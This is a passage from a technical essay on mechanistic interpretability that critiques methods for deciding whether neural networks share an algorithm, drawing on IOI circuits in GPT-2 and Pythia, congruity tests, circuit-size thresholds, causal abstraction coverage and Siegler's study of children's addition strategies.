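The heads that did a given job changed during training. In Pythia-160M, which was trained on 300 billion tokens, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may contribute to this stability, but they did not test this.

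To check whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, they split it into three steps and measured each one:

importance of a step = effect of ablating the heads for that step / effect of ablating all heads that could affect the same destination

For example, Tigges and colleagues compared the S-inhibition heads' effect through the name movers with that of all earlier heads. The steps generally scored above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The final step, in which name movers and copy suppression heads act on the output, scored above 70%. None of the scores shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function, so they concluded that the algorithm was stable.

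This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but the measure is lenient. At each point in training, the researchers selected the heads that currently did each job, and they used only versions of the model in which every type of head was present. If a step scores 60%, other heads account for the remaining 40% of the effect, and those heads could belong to another mechanism that grows or shrinks during training.

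The circuits also differed between models. Pythia-160M had no duplicate token heads in its circuit, while the larger models did. Larger models generally had larger circuits, with a correlation of 0.72 between the number of parameters and the number of components in the circuit. In Pythia, copy suppression heads helped with IOI. Both names already had high scores when the signal reached these heads, which lowered the score of the name that occurred more often.

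GPT-2 medium's negative heads resemble Pythia's more than GPT-2 small's. In both GPT-2 medium and Pythia, these heads lower the score of the wrong name without relying on the S-inhibition heads to direct them. Grouping networks by the role of their negative heads would therefore separate the two GPT-2 models.

### A test that doesn't name the algorithm

Sun and Toneva try to avoid such arguments over descriptions. Their test asks whether two networks share an algorithm without saying what it is. It relies on the principle that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all of these networks, so the test samples a few of them:

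1. For each network, find components that don't matter for the task.
2. Make two variants of each network by changing those components.
3. Run all the variants on the same inputs and record their internal states.
4. Check whether the two variants of one network are closer to each other than to a variant of the other network.

The distance between two variants depends on how well a linear transformation can turn the internal states of one into those of the other. The test tries both directions and uses the larger error. After many repetitions, it gives a score called congruity:

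congruity = 1 − |p1 + p2 − 1|

Here p1 is how often a variant of network 1 is closer to another variant of network 1 than to a variant of network 2, and p2 is the same rate with the two networks swapped. If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, both rates are 0.5 and congruity is 1. If variants of the same network are always closer to each other, both rates are 1 and congruity is 0.

The formula can also give a high score to networks that are easy to tell apart. Suppose all variants of network 1 have nearly the same internal states, and the variants of network 2 each differ from them by a distance of 1 but in unrelated directions. Any two variants of network 2 are then about 1.4 apart, so each is closer to the variants of network 1 than to the other variants of network 2. This makes p1 equal to 1, p2 equal to 0 and congruity equal to 1. Reporting p1 and p2 separately would reveal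 the problem.

### Calibration and scores for IOI

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on their six hand-built solutions to permutation detection, which means checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the solutions sort the list and differ in how they check the result. For example, one tests whether neighboring numbers all differ by the same amount, and another tests whether odd and even numbers alternate. One of the counting solutions replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, then looks for repeats.

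Sun and Toneva trained the 100 variants of each solution so that swapping an intermediate value had the same effect as in the original. The variants had 2 to 6 layers, 2 to 8 attention heads per layer, and internal states with 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Congruity was high between variants of the same solution, so the test can recognize a shared algorithm in networks of quite different sizes.

The IOI experiment compared the internal states of 10 variants of each GPT-2 and Pythia model on 200 sentences. The last column of the table estimates how often siblings are closer, calculated from each average score by assuming that this frequency is the same for both networks and at least 50%.

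| Comparison | Average congruity | Siblings closer |
|---|---|---|
| Among the four sorting solutions | 0.43 | 79% |
| Between sorting and counting solutions | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| IOI, within each of the two model families | 0.73 and 0.92 | 64% and 54% |
| IOI, between GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.13 | 94% |

The average of 0.43 seems to include comparisons of each sorting solution with itself. If those scored close to 1, the average between different sorting solutions would be only about 0.24. Solutions that share the sorting step therefore score as related, but not as the same.

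Sun and Toneva say the IOI scores match earlier manual findings, which they interpret as showing one circuit for the GPT-2 models and a different one for Pythia. But grouping the networks by the role of their negative heads doesn't separate GPT-2 from Pythia. The scores also had exceptions to this split, as they were raised between Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium and between Pythia-410M and GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name mover heads might explain these exceptions.

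The two families also differ in ways unrelated to IOI. They were trained on different data, and they divide text into tokens and represent word order differently. Any of these differences could make their internal states harder to match. The calibration shows that a difference in size alone doesn't make the test fail, but all of its networks solved one small artificial task with the same vocabulary. A useful control would be a task that GPT-2 and Pythia are known to solve in the same way. If congruity between the families were low there too, we could conclude little about IOI from the score of 0.13.

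### Dormant backups among the altered components

The calibration also doesn't test how the IOI variants were made. Sun and Toneva trained new networks for permutation detection, but for IOI they kept each network and altered the attention heads outside its circuit. For example, when the network read a sentence in which John gives something to Mary, these heads produced the output they would have given if Mary were giving it to John.

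This assumes that the altered heads have no part in the algorithm. A dormant backup would violate the assumption unnoticed, because altering it has little effect while the main heads are working. The following analysis describes what could then go wrong; Sun and Toneva do not report such a failure.

Suppose two networks have the same name movers, but only the first has backups, and these are among the heads altered in its variants. The variants still answer correctly, and their internal states resemble the second network's, so congruity is high. If the name movers were ablated, however, the first network would keep most of its performance and the second would fail. The first network's variants would also fail, because their altered backups promote the wrong name. The test would therefore have counted networks with and without a working backup as implementations of the same algorithm.

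Backups that are only partly dormant could also distort the score. In GPT-2 small, these backups contribute more than a fifth of the logit difference before any ablation. Giving them the wrong name would change the internal states and could push siblings further apart. If p1 fell from 1 to 0.6 while p2 stayed at 1, congruity would rise from 0 to 0.4, and two different networks would look related. The effect may be small in practice because the method alters many other heads at the same time.

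The risk depends on which heads count as part of the circuit. The full circuit for GPT-2 small includes the eight known backup name movers, so using it would leave them unaltered. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues included a head only if ablating it reduced the logit difference, a kind of measurement that misses dormant backups.

Sun and Toneva acknowledge that the choice of alterations determines the level at which the test compares algorithms. Altering the backups is therefore defensible if "the same algorithm" refers only to undamaged networks. To compare behavior after damage as well, a researcher could search for backups with conditional co-ablation, leave them unaltered, and repeat the comparison after ablating the name movers in both networks. If congruity dropped sharply in the second comparison, the networks would share a main mechanism but differ in their backups.

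### How many heads carry the answer

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compare networks by circuit size, the number of attention heads in the smallest set that carries the answer. They use pairs of sentences that differ only in which name is repeated. For example, John gives Mary a drink in the first sentence, and Mary gives John a drink in the second. As the network processes the first sentence, they replace the outputs of a set of heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the second. The swap succeeds if the network then prefers the second sentence's answer. A set counts as carrying the answer if its success rate exceeds a threshold.

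He and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that Stanford researchers had trained from scratch. The five were trained the same way except for the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights, among other things. All six models chose the right name at least 98.9% of the time. For each model, He and colleagues tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences, and every single head and every pair of heads among all 144. The table shows the success rate of the best set of each size.

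| Model | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | Circuit size at 90% | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

(The size of 4 for GPT-2 small covers only its 14 most influential heads.)

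Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would change three of the six results. GPT-2 small would need four heads, and the models with seeds 49 and 343 would need three. The five retrained models need different numbers of heads only when the threshold falls between their success rates. At any threshold from 48% to 90%, all five need two heads.

The contrast with GPT-2 small is more robust. For every number of heads up to six, the best set in GPT-2 small does worse than the best set of the same size in each of the other models, so no threshold would reverse the order. But GPT-2 small had a different training recipe as well as a different seed, and the experiment doesn't show which matters.

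Confirming a result close to the threshold also takes a lot of data. He and colleagues simulated the usual practice of measuring success on a batch of sentences and comparing it with the threshold. When the best set was actually half a percentage point below the threshold, this practice gave the wrong conclusion 38% of the time with 100 pairs of sentences and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own method limits such errors to 5%, but it needed about 94,000 interventions to confirm that three heads are enough in GPT-2 small. It needed about 400 to confirm a size of two for the model with seed 81, whose best pair is well above the threshold.

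They also studied IOI in seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. At the 90% threshold, they could determine the exact size for only one model, which needs three heads. For the others they found ranges, the narrowest being 3–4 heads and the widest 2–7. Every range includes three, so all seven models could have the same circuit size. This doesn't contradict the finding by Tigges and colleagues that circuits grow with scale, because Tigges and colleagues counted every component needed to reproduce most of the performance, not just the heads that carry the answer at the last token.

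### Changes in size without changes in accuracy

He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward in six hidden units. The networks had to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At the 90% threshold, the circuit size was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

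The natural algorithm for this task is to remember only whether the count is odd or even, and to reverse that whenever a one appears. A network could store this fact in two units or spread it over four, so all 30 networks could use the same algorithm despite the different sizes.

Circuit size can also change within one network. In the language model with seed 21, He and colleagues measured the best pair of heads at five points in the second half of training:

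| Training steps | Success rate of the best pair | Circuit size at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

Accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout. One mechanism probably became slightly more spread out and then slightly more concentrated. It is much less likely that each circuit size meant a different algorithm, because the model would have had to switch algorithms and later switch back while the underlying success rate moved by less than three percentage points. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit size would have been two at every point.

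### Circuit size and algorithm

He and colleagues use "mechanism" for all the causal rules that determine a system's next state. By that definition, any internal difference is a difference in mechanism, so their title is accurate. The networks could still use the same algorithm, because several heads in one network can share work that a single head does in another. Equal circuit sizes wouldn't show that the algorithms are the same, since the heads could carry quite different information.

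The identity of the heads is more informative than their number. In GPT-2 small, the three heads are 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, three of the four S-inhibition heads. They don't contain the answer, but reduce the name movers' attention to the wrong name. The measurement finds the bottleneck in a longer chain of heads, so it identifies only three of the circuit's 26 heads.

In each of the five retrained models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. The later head might be another S-inhibition head, in which case the retrained models could be using the same steps as GPT-2 small with fewer heads. Or it might be a name mover that carries the answer directly. The models might then still use the same steps, but the swap would be acting on two steps at once.

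A swap with unrelated names could help distinguish these cases. Suppose we run the network on the sentence in which John gives something to Mary, but replace the selected heads' outputs with their outputs on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a drink to". If the selected heads are S-inhibition heads that mainly pass on position, they would cause the name movers to avoid the first name, "Mary", so the network should switch its answer to "John". If they are name movers, they would instead promote "Bob", a name that isn't in the original sentence.

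## Judging sameness by the mechanism used most

The simplest way to compare two networks is to name the algorithm each one uses and check whether the names match. If a network uses several mechanisms, the obvious choice is to name its algorithm after the mechanism it uses most. Under this majority criterion, two networks use the same algorithm if their most used mechanisms have the same name.

### How the criterion works

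The criterion needs a weight w_k(x) for each mechanism k on each input x. The weight could be 1 if the mechanism produces the answer and 0 if it doesn't, or it could be the mechanism's share of the logit difference. The mixture weight is the average over N inputs:

W_k = [w_k(x1) + w_k(x2) + ... + w_k(xN)] / N

Each network is named after the mechanism with the largest W_k. Comparing names ignores how much larger that weight is than the others and on which inputs the network uses the mechanism. With more than two mechanisms, the largest weight can also be well under half, as it was for entity binding in Command R7B.

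Researchers rarely state this criterion, but they often apply something close to it. Enouen and Galhotra compared models partly by which binding mechanism had the largest share. Tigges and colleagues relied on average effects when they judged that Pythia's algorithm for indirect object identification (IOI) was stable. Zhong and colleagues used averaged scores to distinguish Clock networks from Pizza networks.

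Other studies name one algorithm because their method returns only one circuit. Rai and colleagues give two examples, the original IOI study and a study of how GPT-2 completes a range of years with a later year. They warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few inputs use, so such a mechanism could be missing from the circuit before anyone compares weights.

### The case for a single name

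Naming a network after the mechanism it uses most gives the best single prediction of what it will do on a typical input. If a network uses mechanism P on 60% of inputs and Q on the rest, always guessing P is right 60% of the time, while always guessing Q is right 40% of the time. The name is also easy to remember and to test on a new network.

The criterion also tolerates noise. If we required two circuits to match exactly, we would often judge a network to be different from itself, because repeated searches on the same network can find different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that the importance of a connection in GPT-2 small varied greatly between inputs to the task about years. It also repeated circuit searches on bootstrap samples, which are datasets drawn at random from the original inputs, with repeats allowed. Across its models and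 tasks, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.56.

An average over many inputs is much steadier. If the true share of P is 60%, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will usually give a figure within about 3 percentage points of that, so P will almost always be named as the mechanism used most.

But differences between inputs are not always noise. They can also reflect separate mechanisms, which averaging hides.

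### Three networks with two names

In a hypothetical example, three networks each answer the same 100 inputs, using either P or Q on each one.

| Inputs | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | P | P | P |
| 16–49 | P | Q | P |
| 50–60 | P | Q | Q |
| 61–100 | Q | P | Q |
| Share of P | 60% | 55% | 49% |
| Name | P | P | Q |

Networks 1 and 2 have the same name, but they both use P on only 15% of inputs and never both use Q. If each network's mechanism were picked at random for each input, in the same proportions, the two would use the same mechanism on about 51% of inputs.

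Network 3 uses P only on inputs where network 1 also uses it. The two networks use the same mechanism on 89% of inputs, but naming each network after the mechanism it uses most gives them different names, because network 3 uses P on slightly less than half of inputs.

Suppose a researcher wants to study a smaller network in place of network 1. The majority criterion would favor network 2, but network 3 would be a much better substitute because it uses the same mechanism as network 1 on 89 of the 100 inputs, while network 2 does so on only 15.

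Sampling noise is also more likely to change network 3's name than network 1's. If network 3's true share of P over a large set of inputs is 49%, P would come out ahead in about one in four random samples of 1,000 inputs.

The figures of 60% and 55% could also describe two nearly identical networks, one that gets 60% of every answer from P and another that gets 55%.

### The choice of inputs

The same network can get different names on different sets of test inputs. Suppose inputs 1 to 60 in the example are short sums and the rest are long ones. Network 1 then uses P on short sums and Q on long ones, so its name is P on this dataset. On a dataset with 40% short sums, its name would be Q.

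The two routes that Niwa and colleagues found for facts that change over time are a realistic case, because the balance between them depends on the type of question. Suppose the route through the person's name accounts for 70% of the effect on questions about political offices and 40% on questions about sports teams. It would then be the main route only if more than a third of the questions were about offices, and that proportion depends on how the researcher built the dataset.

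According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, earlier studies had varied the search method, the ablation, the prompt template and the token position, but had mostly not tested the effect of changing only the input distribution. Changing the inputs doesn't always matter, as their circuits for common and rare words showed. If a network's algorithm is named after the mechanism it uses most, new inputs can change the name only if they change how much the network uses each mechanism.

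Comparing names from two separate papers is particularly risky because the papers may have used different inputs. The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* describes a well-known example of this problem, called Simpson's paradox. In 1973, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programs. Yet women had a higher admission rate than men in each of the four departments the chapter lists. Women's overall rate was lower because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

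The same thing could happen with mechanisms. In this invented example, the first network uses P more than the second on both kinds of sum, but only the second is named P:

| | P on short sums | P on long sums | Short sums in the dataset | P overall | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 70% | 30% | 20% | 38% | Q |
| Second network | 60% | 20% | 80% | 52% | P |

If both papers had used equal numbers of short and long sums, P's share would have been 50% in the first network and 40% in the second.

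### Different measures of "most"

The mechanism that a network uses on the most inputs may not contribute the most to its answers, and removing it may not do the most damage. In another invented example, a network uses three mechanisms, P, Q and R, on separate sets of inputs. When a researcher ablates P or Q, later components repair some of the loss, but they repair none of it when the researcher ablates R.

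| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs | **50%** | 30% | 20% |
| Logit difference when used | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of the average logit difference | 28% | **50%** | 22% |
| Loss repaired after ablation | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Drop in the average logit difference | 0.20 | 0.18 | **0.40** |

We would name the network after P if we counted inputs, Q if we added up contributions, and R if we measured the damage from removing each mechanism. All three measures are reasonable. Counting inputs shows how widely the network uses a mechanism, adding up contributions shows which mechanisms produce the scores in the intact network, and measuring damage shows which mechanisms the network can't replace.

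The name movers in GPT-2 small directly supply nearly all of the logit difference, but ablating them does little damage. Li and Subramani found another conflict of this kind when they ablated the components that recur on at least half of a task's inputs. They compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from ablating a random set of the same size and component types.

On a logic task, the same heads and MLP blocks recurred on most inputs, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating a random set. Few single neurons recurred, but across the tasks as a whole, ablating those few did more damage relative to a random set than ablating the recurring heads and blocks did. So a network doesn't necessarily depend most on the components it uses most often.

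The two scoring methods in this study also ranked the components' importance differently, with an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same input. These results are for individual components, not complete mechanisms, but if a researcher compared mechanisms by adding up component scores, the result would also depend on the scoring method.

### Siegler's study of children's addition

Psychologists have faced the same problem. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) warned experimenters to "never average over methods", because doing so produces garbage or, even worse, a false regularity. In its classic example, each person masters a task suddenly but at a different time, so the group's average performance rises gradually.

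The psychologist Robert Siegler found a false regularity of this kind in a 1987 study of children's addition, "The perils of averaging data over strategies". The standard account at the time was the min model, in which first and second graders add by counting up from the larger number. For 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". The number of steps equals the smaller number, so solution times should rise linearly with it. Studies in Europe and North America had confirmed this prediction for groups and for individual children.

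*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) describes a 1987 study in which Siegler recorded how long young children took to solve simple sums and how they said they had solved them. When he averaged over all trials, solution times again rose linearly with the smaller number. From these averages alone, he would have drawn the usual conclusion that the children consistently counted up from the larger number.

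The children's reports contradicted this. The children described five strategies, and most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

Siegler then grouped the solution times by the strategy the child reported. On trials where children said they had counted up from the larger number, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than it explained across all trials together. For every other strategy, it explained less than 40%. This is good evidence that the reports were mostly accurate, because inaccurate reports would not have separated the trials so well.

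In a later experiment, however, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use* found that the reports of 106 Dutch children were largely consistent with known patterns of speed, accuracy and errors.

The average times could match the min model because children choose strategies to suit the problem. Siegler found that they counted up from the larger number most often when the smaller number was very small and the two numbers were far apart. A computer simulation reproduced this pattern and much of the children's speed and accuracy. It mostly recalled the answer from memory when both numbers were small, and mostly counted from one when both were large. Slow strategies therefore become more common as the smaller number grows, which raises the average time.

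A simplified example shows how far this can go. Suppose a child never counts up from the larger number. Recalling an answer takes 2 seconds and counting from one takes 8. If the smaller number is m, the child counts from one on 10% × m of trials and recalls the answer on the rest. The average time is then

2 × (1 − 0.1m) + 8 × 0.1m = 2 + 0.6m

This is a perfectly straight line, as the min model predicts, although the child never uses the min strategy. An averaged result can therefore fit an algorithm that nobody used.

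The majority criterion might not have prevented the mistake in Siegler's study. With five strategies, "min" could have been the most used at 36% of trials, so it could have been the correct label under the criterion while being wrong for the other 64%.

The name a child got would also have depended on the problems in the test. Kindergartners and first graders counted up from the larger number much more often on 9 + 1 than on 5 + 5, where they more often counted from one. A child could therefore get a different name on a test of sums like 9 + 1 than on a test of sums like 5 + 5.

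Researchers can't get reliable self-reports from networks, but they can still copy Siegler's check. They can group the inputs by the mechanism the network appears to use on each, then test whether the proposed algorithm fits the inputs assigned to it better than the rest. If it fits all the groups equally well, either the network uses one mechanism or the grouping is wrong. The grouping must not depend on how well the algorithm fits each input, just as the children's reports were separate from their solution times.

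### When the criterion is defensible

The example of networks 1 and 2 is the worst case for its percentages. If two networks use P on shares a and b of the same inputs, they must both use it on at least a + b − 1 of them. This gives the following guarantees:

| Share of P in each network | Inputs on which both must use P |
|---|---|
| 60% and 55% | at least 15% |
| 75% and 75% | at least 50% |
| 80% and 80% | at least 60% |
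| 90% and 90% | at least 80% |

A shared name is therefore informative when the leading mechanism dominates in both networks, but it gives little information when that mechanism is only slightly ahead. The guarantee also holds for mechanisms that are active together, if we measure the networks' overlap on each input by the smaller of their two weights. It applies only if researchers tested both networks on the same inputs and measured the weights the same way.

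Some psychologists already require one strategy to have a large lead over the others before they name it as a person's strategy. Fincham and Anderson (1999), in *The Roles of Modeling, Microanalysis and Response Strategy*, analyzed an experiment in which 47 people learned rules about the times of sports events. One rule was that the second skydiving event took place two days after the first, and one hour earlier in the day. Given either time, participants had to enter both by clicking on a screen. They practiced each rule mostly in one direction, such as working out the second time from the first.

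Fincham and Anderson named a participant's strategy only if they clicked in a consistent order on at least 80% of trials for every rule in both directions. Sixteen people entered the given time first and then the one they had to work out, eight always worked from left to right, and eight used other consistent orders. The remaining 15 didn't meet the standard for any strategy.

Participants were on average about 250 milliseconds faster in the direction they had practiced more, but this average obscured a difference between the two groups. Those who entered the given time first were about 470 milliseconds faster, while those who worked from left to right showed no difference.

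Fincham and Anderson classified people by their clicks on the last day of the experiment, so even an 80% threshold can miss differences in how they worked earlier. Six of the eight people who worked from left to right that day had started with the other strategy and switched gradually. Similarly, a network's label describes the version that researchers tested and may not fit earlier versions from the same training run.

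For networks, the most-used mechanism's lead over the others should also be larger than the measurement error. The same mechanism should rank first whether researchers count the inputs on which the network uses it, add up its contributions to the output or measure the damage from removing it. If these measures disagree, a name based on the leading mechanism has to include the measure, as in "P by number of inputs".

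Even then, the name is suitable only for questions about typical inputs. It can help a researcher decide which mechanism to study first or predict roughly how a network will perform on more inputs of the same kind. It is a poor basis for predicting rare failures, because two networks that both use P on 99% of inputs can do completely different things on the other 1%.

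## Judging sameness by coverage, weights and response to intervention

The coverage criterion starts from a stated algorithm and measures the share of inputs that the algorithm explains, rather than identifying the mechanism a network uses most. Two networks count as the same if one algorithm explains at least a chosen share of inputs, such as 90%, in both. Whether an algorithm explains an input depends on the test, and researchers have mostly used interchange interventions.

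### Inputs that fit one algorithm perfectly

*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) studied the language model BERT on 2,678 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one word, such as "flowers" and "plants", and the model had to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Holding flowers implies holding plants, but negation reverses the implication, so not holding plants implies not holding flowers. A simple algorithm can work out which word is more general, store the result, and reverse it if the sentences contain "not".

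In one experiment, researchers copied the internal state at one location from each example into the run on every other example, making about 7 million swaps. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the output that the proposed algorithm predicts. In a set where every example is linked to every other, the algorithm correctly predicts the output of every swap.

The largest such set found had 98 examples, and three others had 63, 47 and 37. Together, these four sets cover only 9% of the dataset. Larger sets may exist, because the search was not exhaustive and covered only one of 36 candidate locations. If swaps had changed the output at random, even a set of 21 would have been extremely unlikely.

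*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used the same kind of search to compare BERT with an older recurrent network. In a sample of 1,000 examples, the algorithm held on much larger subsets in BERT than in the recurrent network.

This measure is fragile because a set passes only if every swap succeeds. A set of 100 examples has 9,900 possible swaps, so even if each one independently had a 99% chance of success, the set would almost never pass.

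### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, relax this requirement by letting different algorithms explain different inputs. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then wrote seven candidate algorithms, which differ in what they store before producing the answer.

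For example, suppose the network is adding 4 + 2 + 8, and a researcher replaces the stored value with the one from 3 + 6 + 1. The algorithms predict different answers:

| Stored value | Value from 3 + 6 + 1 | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 3 | 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 |
| Second number | 6 | 4 + 6 + 8 = 18 |
| Third number | 1 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 |
| First + second | 9 | 9 + 8 = 17 |
| Second + third | 7 | 4 + 7 = 11 |
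| First + third | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

The last algorithm is trivial because it does not specify how the network computes the sum. For each algorithm and layer, Pîslar and colleagues used a trained search to find the part of the internal state that best plays the role of the stored value.

In the first four layers, the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the full sum remained. In between, every algorithm except the trivial one was only partly accurate. The best partial sum was first + second, probably because the network has access to the first number but not the third when it processes the second.

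A combined causal model divides the inputs among the algorithms. For instance, a network might add the first two numbers first if the first number is 3 or less, and the last two first if it is from 4 to 6. Pîslar and colleagues build the division greedily:

1. For each algorithm, test the swaps between every pair of inputs. A pair scores 1 if both directions match the algorithm, 0.5 if one does, and 0 if neither does.
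2. Rank the inputs by how well they do with the others.
3. Add inputs to a group in that order while the group's average score stays at or above a threshold, such as 0.9.
4. Give the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
5. Assign any inputs left over to the trivial algorithm.

The threshold sets the faithfulness, and the strength of the explanation is its coverage:

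strength = 1 − (inputs given to the trivial algorithm / all inputs)

Faithfulness and strength trade off against each other. Assigning every input to the trivial algorithm gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength. Replacing it with a single non-trivial algorithm for all inputs raises strength to its maximum but usually lowers faithfulness.

At layer 7, combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the threshold was between 0.9 and 1. For example, an algorithm that stores the third number and one that stores the sum of the second and third covered more inputs together than either did alone. At a threshold of 0.8, combinations no longer had this advantage.

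### Coverage in the Boolean task

Pîslar and colleagues gave exact figures for a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluates expressions such as "not (X and not Y)". When no failed swaps were allowed, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the 64 possible inputs. Combining an algorithm that stores X with one that stores X after applying its own "not" (if it has one) covered 75%. The best reported combination covered 88%. One of its algorithms stores whether X has its own "not", and the other stores X after applying both that "not" and any "not" outside the brackets.

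These figures need a baseline, because a swap that does nothing can also match an algorithm. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs. Within that group, replacing X with its value from another input should never change the answer, so a swap that does nothing would match perfectly and cover 50% of inputs. An algorithm that stores X after its own "not" could cover half of the remaining inputs in the same way, for a total of 75%.

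So neither the single algorithms nor the 75% combination did better than ineffective swaps could have. The swaps may still have had an effect, but coverage alone can't show that they did. The 88% is better evidence of an effect, because ineffective swaps could reach at most 75% with those two algorithms if each was applied to one group of inputs.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts avoided this problem by requiring some swaps in each set to change the output. The addition task is also less vulnerable to it, since only 10% of its inputs share the same first number.

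The baseline matters even more at lower thresholds. At 0.8, each algorithm alone covered all 64 inputs. But a swap of X should change the answer only about a quarter of the time, because X differs in half of the swaps and affects the answer in half of those. A swap that had no effect on the network would therefore score about 0.75 over the whole dataset, only slightly below the threshold.

### Coverage in two networks

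As with shared mechanisms, an algorithm that explains 90% of inputs in each of two networks may explain as few as 80% in both. With 75% coverage in one network and 88% in the other, the overlap could be as low as 63%. Researchers who have tested both networks on the same inputs can report the overlap itself instead of the two separate figures.

One could instead call two networks the same if they use the same algorithm on at least 80% of inputs. This rule is not transitive. In a hypothetical example, three networks use algorithm P or Q on each of 100 inputs:

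| Inputs | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | P | P | Q |
| 21–80 | P | P | P |
| 81–100 | P | Q | Q |

Suppose that, out of 100 inputs, networks A and B agree on 80, B and C agree on 80, and A and C agree on only 60. If 80% agreement is enough to count two networks as the same but 60% is not, then A is the same as B and B is the same as C, but A is not the same as C. In a chain of six networks where each agrees with the next on 80% of inputs, the first and last might not agree on any.

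Comparing every network with one fixed algorithm, P, prevents such chains. If P explains at least 90% of inputs in each network, then it explains both networks in any pair on at least 80% of inputs. But chains can form again if a network can pass the test for two algorithms, as GPT-2 small did in the Boolean task at the 0.8 threshold. A network that passes only for P would then match one that passes for both P and Q, which would match a third that passes only for Q.

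Inputs that fit no stated rule can't be counted as agreement, even when they are the same inputs in both networks. The trivial algorithm fits any network that solves the task, so the two networks could handle these inputs in completely different ways. If the same 20% of inputs are left over in both networks and the networks agree on the rest, their true agreement could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

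### Groups chosen after the fact

The greedy method puts an input in a group because the swaps worked, then scores the group on the same swaps. This guarantees high faithfulness, so the only informative result is how many inputs the groups cover. That number also tends to rise with the number of candidate algorithms. In the extreme, every input could have its own group, which would leave no swaps to test.

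The score also leaves out swaps between groups. If two algorithms each cover half of the 1,000 sums, only half of all pairs lie within a group. The other half could help show whether the division is real. If swapping first + second works just as well between groups as within one, there is little reason to separate the groups.

A fairer test would sort half of the inputs, look for a rule that describes the groups, and use that rule to assign the other half before running any swaps on that half. Dividing inputs by the size of the first number is such a rule, but Pîslar and colleagues use it only as an illustration. In their experiments, the algorithm assigned inputs one by one.

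Some evidence suggests that such rules exist. The 98 examples in BERT's largest set used only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words, so the set is far from a random sample. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) divide inputs into those an algorithm explains well and those it explains poorly, then look for what distinguishes them. This is a good use of groups chosen after the fact because it produces a hypothesis that researchers can test on new inputs.

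### Errors and rare inputs

High coverage can also hide a failure to explain rare but important inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes. The network ranked the wrong name above the right one on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. With mean ablation, four circuits matched its choice on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

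The original 26-head circuit reproduced 15.2% of the network's errors and agreed with the network about 98.8% of the time overall. A program that always gave the right name would agree slightly more often, 99.1% of the time, while reproducing none of the errors.

The rarity of wrong answers in the examples used to find a circuit doesn't fully explain why the circuit reproduces them less often than right answers. On a set of difficult science questions, a Gemma model got 38% of these examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and 54.4% of its wrong ones. Some of the gap arises because models often favor their wrong answers only narrowly, so a small disturbance can change them. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the models favored by similar margins, several gaps on the science questions shrank, but a gap remained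 for every IOI circuit.

They then looked for what the 26-head circuit was missing. Restoring the outputs of additional heads, at 63 head-position pairs in total, raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of a similar kind reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors.

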